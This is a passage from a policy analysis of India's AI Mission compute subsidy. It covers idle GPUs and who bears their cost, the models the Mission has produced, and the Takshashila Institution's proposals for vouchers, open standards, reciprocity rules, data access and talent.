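Some of the missing demand has gone to foreign companies. The Ken reports that startups are choosing Microsoft, Amazon and Google because their venture funding comes with cloud credits. An H100 at ₹92 an hour is cheap by world standards, but startups pay nothing for these companies' GPUs until their credits run out. The large cloud companies also offer developer tools and technical support, which Kanishk Agrawal of the IT firm Judge Group India thinks cheap GPUs alone cannot match. This explanation fits startups much better than government departments, which do not raise venture capital. Startups'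 use of these clouds is also consistent with Takshashila's worry about developers becoming locked in to one cloud.

The mix of chips is a less convincing explanation. Subbarao told Singh that a major portion of the GPUs suit inference (running a finished model) better than training a frontier model. Yet 14,376 of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round were Nvidia H100s or H200s, by Business Standard's figures, and companies use both to train large models. GPUs suited to inference would also suit most startups, since more than 60% of those asking for GPUs wanted them for inference, according to Abhijeet Kate, a co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions. The chip mix may still be a problem for the few companies that need thousands of connected GPUs at once.

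Kate complained that a seven-day limit on leases makes it risky to fine-tune a model, or train an existing model further for a particular job. The tender lists prices for bookings of up to twelve months, so the limit presumably applies only to some users. Subbarao worried about reliability because AIRAWAT, an older government AI supercomputer, had suffered outages.

Weak demand, partly because free credits draw users elsewhere, probably explains more of the idle capacity than slow approvals do. The evidence is not conclusive, because the ministry's March and August figures count approved projects, not applications. A long queue of good applicants would support Takshashila's explanation (slow approvals) over Rhodium's (weak demand).

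### Who pays for the idle GPUs

Under the early tenders, suppliers bear the cost of unused GPUs. Renting out the roughly 25,700 unused GPUs for a year at the average price of ₹115 an hour would bring in about ₹2,590 crore, which suppliers lose unless they find other customers.

The government spends less when GPUs are idle, which is one reason the Mission has spent so little. If the 7,418 GPUs in use ran all year at the average price, the bill would be about ₹750 crore, and a 40% subsidy would cost the government ₹300 crore. The government's cost would be higher if model builders do get all their compute free.

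Under the newest tender, the government instead buys five years of time on 10,000 GPUs, whether or not it is used. If 78% of these GPUs also sat idle, the government would pay between ₹390 crore and ₹1,150 crore a year for unused time at on-demand prices, depending on the chip. The upper figure is more than the Mission's entire budget for 2026-27.

By August 2026 the government had also ordered a large AI system of its own for a state data centre in Delhi, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The order is probably part of a plan, which MeitY described to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, to add 3,000 "sovereign" GPUs to those of private suppliers. The state will also bear the cost of any time this system sits idle.

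### What the GPUs have produced

Sarvam has produced the most so far, using a reported ₹247 crore of compute. By August 2026 it had launched a product called Indus and two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). The larger model is slightly smaller than the 120-billion-parameter one the government announced in April 2025, but it exceeds the Mission's target of 100 billion.

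The same August reply named three other developers with finished work. Gnani.ai had launched a model that turns speech directly into speech, BharatGen had multilingual models and Avataar AI had a video generator. By then the government had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. Its hackathons and innovation challenges had led to 62 prototypes, and public bodies were using 20 AI tools that came out of them.

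More models arrived at the end of the year. *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan, 2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Indian media reports of a new series called Chariot-1. Lan, who works at a Chinese foreign-policy institute, praises its developers for training the models from scratch and concentrating on voice and Indian languages.

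The Mission has therefore produced models, which it might not have done if it had only listed GPUs on a website. But the number of launches does not show whether people use the models, or how good they are compared with ones that Indian companies could download for free.

Sarvam's business suggests that free models are attractive. In November 2026 it announced a service that runs open-weight models for customers, including several from China. Critics asked why a company with subsidised GPUs was building a business on foreign models. According to Amar Ujala's Hindi newspaper report *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), the government denied that Sarvam had misused its support, saying that the support was for developing Indian models and that the company's commercial services were separate. Sarvam said its commercial platform ran on GPUs bought with private investment.

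If accurate, that answers the charge of misuse, although a subsidy for one part of a company leaves it more of its own money to spend on the rest. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think the argument about Sarvam's conduct misses the larger problem. In their view, the government has backed a few champions without creating the conditions for an industry, which would also need companies that make chips, data, security products and applications.

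The Rhodium Group says more bluntly that India's sovereign AI effort "has run into walls from trying to build frontier models from scratch" and that this makes Chinese models attractive. Sarvam's new service fits Reddy's 2024 prediction that Indian companies would do better at applications than at world-class models, but it does not prove Rhodium's claim, since a cloud business can sell other companies' models alongside its own.

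## How Takshashila would redesign the support

### Paying in time instead of money

In its February 2026 post on compute, the Takshashila Institution argued that a subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one. Because the government has a limited supply of GPU time to offer below the market price, it restricts who can apply and checks what they plan to do. Users save money but have to wait for approval.

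To qualify for subsidised GPUs, a startup must be recognised by the government's industry department and show experience with AI. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each, or an equivalent citation record. These rules probably exclude some of the people who would gain most from cheap GPUs, such as new lecturers with few publications and people founding their first AI company.

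Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours get automatic approval once a month, and a committee reviews anything larger. A request to run six GPUs for 30 days (4,320 GPU-hours) passes automatically, while one for 64 GPUs over the same period (46,080 GPU-hours) needs the committee's approval. Within the automatic limit, a team could run 64 GPUs for just over three days, which is enough for a trial but probably not for training a large model.

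The table prices both jobs on H100s, at ₹92 an hour with the full 40% subsidy and ₹218 an hour at the market rate. The market rate is the low end of the government's March 2025 benchmark, and prices may have changed since then. The last row assumes that a ten-person team costs ₹20 lakh a month and can do nothing useful while it waits.

| | 6 GPUs for 30 days | 64 GPUs for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 4,320 | 46,080 |
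| Approval | Automatic, monthly | Committee |
| Cost with full subsidy | ₹4.0 lakh | ₹42.4 lakh |
| Cost at market rate | ₹9.4 lakh | ₹100.5 lakh |
| Saving | ₹5.4 lakh | ₹58.1 lakh |
| Delay that cancels the saving | 8 days | 87 days |

The saving grows with the number of GPU-hours, while the cost of waiting depends on the size of the team. A long review can therefore be worthwhile for a big job, but even a short wait can wipe out the saving on a small one. An application that arrives at a random point in a monthly cycle waits about 15 days on average, nearly twice the eight days in the table.

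This depends heavily on the assumption about the team. Two people costing ₹4 lakh a month could wait 41 days for the small job before they lost money, and most teams have other work in the meantime. Takshashila gives no figure for how long approvals take, so it has not shown that delays usually cost more than the subsidy saves.

If the quick route is only for unsubsidised requests, as the Centre for Society and Policy describes it, the small user's saving falls to ₹2.8 lakh.

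Takshashila's explanation for the paperwork, that the government has to ration a limited supply of subsidised compute, is also doubtful because the same post calls the portal heavily underutilised. Giving an idle GPU to a new user takes nothing away from anyone else. The government still pays part of the bill, so it has a reason to turn away people who would waste GPU time or resell it. But it has spent far less than it planned and could afford to approve many more requests after lighter checks. The idle GPUs therefore strengthen Takshashila's case for faster approval.

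### Vouchers for any cloud

Takshashila would replace the portal with "open compute clusters", a mix of public and private clouds that users could access in similar ways. The government would give users vouchers to spend at any cloud that met its conditions. Takshashila mentions Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as well as local companies. Users would log in to a service they already knew and start work immediately, with no quotas.

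Officials already call the present scheme a voucher model. According to the news site AI Spectrum India, Krishnan of MeitY said the ministry first considered subsidising GPU farms directly but decided this would distort the market. The present support, however, is tied to an approved project, and users can spend it only with a supplier on the government's list, at the tender price. Takshashila's voucher would let users choose the supplier.

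That freedom could lose the tender's low prices. The government now pays up to 40% of the hourly price of an H100, or ₹61 of ₹153. If it paid the same share at a cloud charging ₹218, it would spend ₹87 an hour. If it paid a fixed ₹61 instead, the user's share would rise from ₹92 to ₹157. Takshashila does not choose between a percentage and a fixed amount. A fixed amount seems better, because users would have a reason to look for the cheapest cloud, and the suppliers on the present list could still win their business.

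The government would also have to ration the vouchers, because its budget is limited even if GPUs are plentiful. It could give the same small voucher to everyone who passes a simple test. A ₹1 lakh voucher would buy about 650 hours on an H100 at the tender price, and 10,000 vouchers would cost ₹100 crore, a tenth of the Mission's 2026-27 budget.

Small vouchers would suit researchers, students and new startups but would be far too small for a company like Sarvam, whose compute cost about ₹247 crore. Someone would still have to judge requests that large, and model builders hold over four-fifths of the committed subsidy. Vouchers could therefore speed up access for most users, but a committee would continue to allocate most of the money.

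Some of the public money would go to foreign clouds, even though Takshashila worries that developers will get locked in to them. A roundtable note from the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, describes how cloud credits from big technology companies steer startups towards building on those companies' models. A public voucher valid on the same clouds could make this worse.

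The government could limit the damage by accepting only cloud providers that waive exit fees for voucher users and run their workloads in Indian data centres. Amazon and Microsoft might refuse, since the whole compute pillar is worth only about $105 million a year.

Government departments would have less choice than startups about where to spend a voucher. According to Tech Policy Press, an online policy journal, a MeitY memorandum of 20 March 2026 effectively directs central and state governments to keep all non-classified data on government-owned or sovereign clouds. Private companies on the ministry's list may store only applications and data that the public could obtain under the Right to Information Act. Many departments would break this rule by spending a voucher on a foreign cloud.

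### Standard interfaces and open hardware

A voucher that works on any cloud is of little use if switching clouds means rewriting software. Takshashila therefore wants the clouds to share standard APIs, the rules one program follows to send requests to another.

India already has a similar project. In May 2024 People+ai, part of the non-profit EkStep Foundation, launched Open Cloud Compute, a network meant to bring many small data centres into one marketplace. Customers could choose among them by processing power, response time or location. Its 24 early partners included AMD, Oracle and Dell.

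Reddy and colleagues thought the project could lower barriers for small suppliers and reduce dependence on foreign clouds. They also saw two risks, both familiar from UPI, India's instant-payment system. The body that runs the network could interfere too much, as they think UPI's operator did when it capped the share of transactions any one app could handle. Or a few large companies could dominate the network even though it is open, as Google Pay and PhonePe dominate UPI. Reddy and colleagues also asked who would pay to maintain the network and whether Amazon and Google could join.

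A marketplace of small data centres would work better for running a finished model or adapting a small one, which can take just a few GPUs in one place, than for training a large model. Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs with very fast connections between them, which a developer cannot easily assemble from dozens of suppliers.

Takshashila also favours hardware based on the Open Compute Project, an industry group whose members share designs for servers and data-centre equipment. Shared designs can cut costs and make it easier to mix equipment from different manufacturers. They do much less to reduce dependence on Nvidia, because an open server can still contain Nvidia chips that run the company's CUDA software.

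Translation programs such as ZLUDA let CUDA software run on rival chips, but Nvidia's licence prohibits them. In 2024, Reddy and colleagues suggested that India use its large workforce of chip designers and pay for software that would let AI programs run on other hardware, though they said the idea needed more study. If the idea worked, it would weaken Nvidia's hold on developers more than open server designs could.

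### Open models or shares in Sarvam

Takshashila would add a reciprocity rule requiring users of subsidised GPUs to release the resulting models and datasets openly. Other developers could then build on the work without paying to repeat it. The rule would also make it easier to check what the public had paid for, because outsiders can test a published model. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan say a company that receives public support must remain accountable for the technology it was expected to develop.

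A company would accept the rule only if the subsidy was worth more than what it lost by publishing. Sarvam's reported subsidy was ₹98.68 crore, and its mid-2026 funding round valued it at $1.5 billion, or about ₹13,000 crore. If publishing its models cut that value by more than 0.8%, Sarvam would do better to refuse the money. But a company that planned to publish anyway, perhaps to attract users, would lose nothing by accepting the rule. The rule would probably deter companies that sell access to a model more than those that sell services built around one.

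The rule is easier to justify when the state pays the whole GPU bill. Das (2025), in *India AI Mission scales up with 16k GPUs, new models*, reported that three startups chosen in May 2025 would get free GPUs to train their models. A company that pays 60% of the bill has a stronger case for keeping the model it trains.

The government would also have to define "openly". Reddy and colleagues describe a six-level scale by the AI researcher Irene Solaiman, which runs from fully closed to fully open. At the level just below fully open, anyone can download the model. Requiring this level would let other developers use a model without forcing a hospital, for example, to publish the patient records used to train it. The government could also let companies keep a model private for about a year before releasing it.

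So far the government seems to prefer shares. Sarvam gave it compulsorily convertible debentures, debt that must turn into shares, in return for subsidised GPU time, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*, which cites the Economic Times. The conversion, due during a $300 million funding round, would give the government about 1% to 2% of the company. An official told the Economic Times that the state should get some value for its support, even though it had not invested money directly.

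At the $1.5 billion valuation, the stake would be worth between ₹130 crore and ₹260 crore, which is more than the reported subsidy, so on paper the government would recover its money. The upper end is close to the full ₹247 crore cost of Sarvam's compute. This fits reports that model builders get their GPUs free, although the terms of the conversion could also explain it.

Shares pay the public only if the company does well, and they give other developers nothing. They let a company keep its technology private, so they should deter fewer firms than a reciprocity rule. But they make the government part-owner of one company while it decides how much compute that company's rivals get. The government could ask for both shares and reciprocity, but publishing a model might lower the value of the government's shares. For university labs, which have no shares to offer, only the reciprocity rule makes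 sense.

### Data and open-source software

Takshashila would also shift attention from compute to data. AIKosh already does part of what Takshashila wanted from the shared data platform it proposed in *Pathways*.

Reddy and colleagues have a more ambitious plan, based on the principle that data should be open to the taxpayers who paid for it. Developers of medical AI in India often rely on American or British datasets, which may not represent Indian patients. The archives of the state broadcasters, Doordarshan and All India Radio, contain speech and video in many languages and could improve Indian language models.

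Government departments store data in separate databases, often in formats that can't be used to train AI. Reddy and colleagues therefore propose a body of data scientists and security experts that would set common standards and audit departments. It would handle only non-personal and anonymised data. Participants at Takshashila's roundtable on the paper warned that cleaning the data and training staff would take a lot of work. The new body would add something the Mission lacks, because listing datasets on a website like AIKosh cannot make departments produce good ones.

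For the datasets pillar, a lack of money is probably a smaller obstacle than a lack of authority over departments. Krishnan told AI Spectrum India that "data is as fundamental to AI as compute", yet the datasets budget is so small that adding a tenth of the compute budget would more than triple it. But the extra money would achieve little if departments refused to share their data.

The Dialogue, an Indian policy think tank, surveyed 308 stakeholders and found that a shortage of skilled people and a lack of standardised data held back Indian AI more than market concentration did, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). This finding gives some support to Takshashila's emphasis on data but undercuts its early focus on competition.

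Takshashila also wants regular grants for open-source AI, including projects based abroad. Indian developers can use good open software wherever it is made, and paying to improve it may be cheaper than building an Indian version. Participants at the roundtable suggested funding open models for services that people need but cannot afford, such as oral cancer screening. The grants may be hard to defend politically because foreign companies would benefit too.

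Personal data needs a different approach. From May 2027, India's data protection law will require "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous" consent, according to the International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework*. Getting such consent from everyone in a large training dataset would be difficult. In a Takshashila post published on 2 November 2026, Anwesha Sen, who manages the institution's technology and policy programme, considered whether data cleanrooms could solve this problem.

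A cleanroom lets a developer train a model on data without seeing it. *Privacy in the Age of AI*, by the technology think tank iSPIRT, describes how secure hardware and privacy guarantees together allow computation without revealing the raw records. iSPIRT promotes this approach as part of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), India's system for sharing personal data by consent. In its *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*, a hospital or bank would keep its data and the model would train where the data is.

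Reddy and colleagues judged in 2024 that DEPA's design did not suit training. Cleanrooms are meant to fix this, but they do not remove every risk. A trained model can memorise personal details and reveal them later. Developers can reduce this risk by adding random noise during training, though this usually makes the model less accurate. Using a cleanroom also does not by itself provide the consent that the law requires.

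Takshashila offers much less on startup finance, although this is the Mission's third-largest pillar. Panicker and Shet cover training data and the state of India's deeptech startups in *#124 From Open Web to Walled Gardens*, an issue of Takshashila's newsletter.

### Diffusion, talent and research

By late 2026, Takshashila was writing often about AI diffusion. Reddy and his colleague Rijesh Panicker published *Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion* on 30 September. Goswami followed with the Indian Express column *India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results* on 15 October and the blog post *AI infrastructure development is not the same as AI diffusion* on 27 October.

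Nitin Pai (2025) made an early case for this emphasis in *India Can Play a Role in Shaping How AI Diffuses Through Society*. He argued that because of the Chinese company DeepSeek, more of the value in AI would soon come from using it than from developing it, since anyone with above-average computer skills could now use open models close to the best available. He thought public policy could influence how AI spread.

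The government's economists have shown some sympathy for this view. The January 2026 Economic Survey argued against copying the capital-intensive AI models of advanced economies, according to *Chapter 14* (2026), a summary by the exam-coaching company Vision IAS.

If Pai is right, compute support should favour people who run and adapt existing models over people who train new ones. The Mission now spends mostly on training. Small vouchers would shift some support to the first group, but they would directly help only users who rent GPUs. A clinic that uses AI through an app rents none, so it gains from the subsidy only if the app's developer passes on the saving. The number of onboarded GPUs is therefore a poor measure of diffusion.

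Debjani Ghosh, a former head of the Indian software industry's association, said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that India needs to both spread AI and do frontier research, partly because it has to be able to turn its own data into intelligence.

Anirudh Suri reached a similar conclusion in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in February 2025. He argued that Indian policy had concentrated on compute and Indian-language models and neglected talent, data and research. His view on data was close to Takshashila's, but he stressed that global technology companies hold most of the data that Indians generate online. Opening government archives would not change that. Reddy and colleagues would partly address this by letting people move their data between companies and decide who may use it.

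Takshashila's own figures support Suri on talent and research. India produces nearly twice as many master's graduates in engineering as the United States but less than a third as many PhDs, according to sources that Reddy and colleagues cite. It ranks third in the number of AI papers but 16th on a measure that also counts citations. India spends 0.64% of its GDP on research and development, compared with 2.4% in China.

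Cheap compute could persuade some researchers to stay in India, since few can do ambitious work without it. But they also need good colleagues, stable funding and supervisors who can train new researchers. Providing these will take much longer than changing the portal's approval rules.
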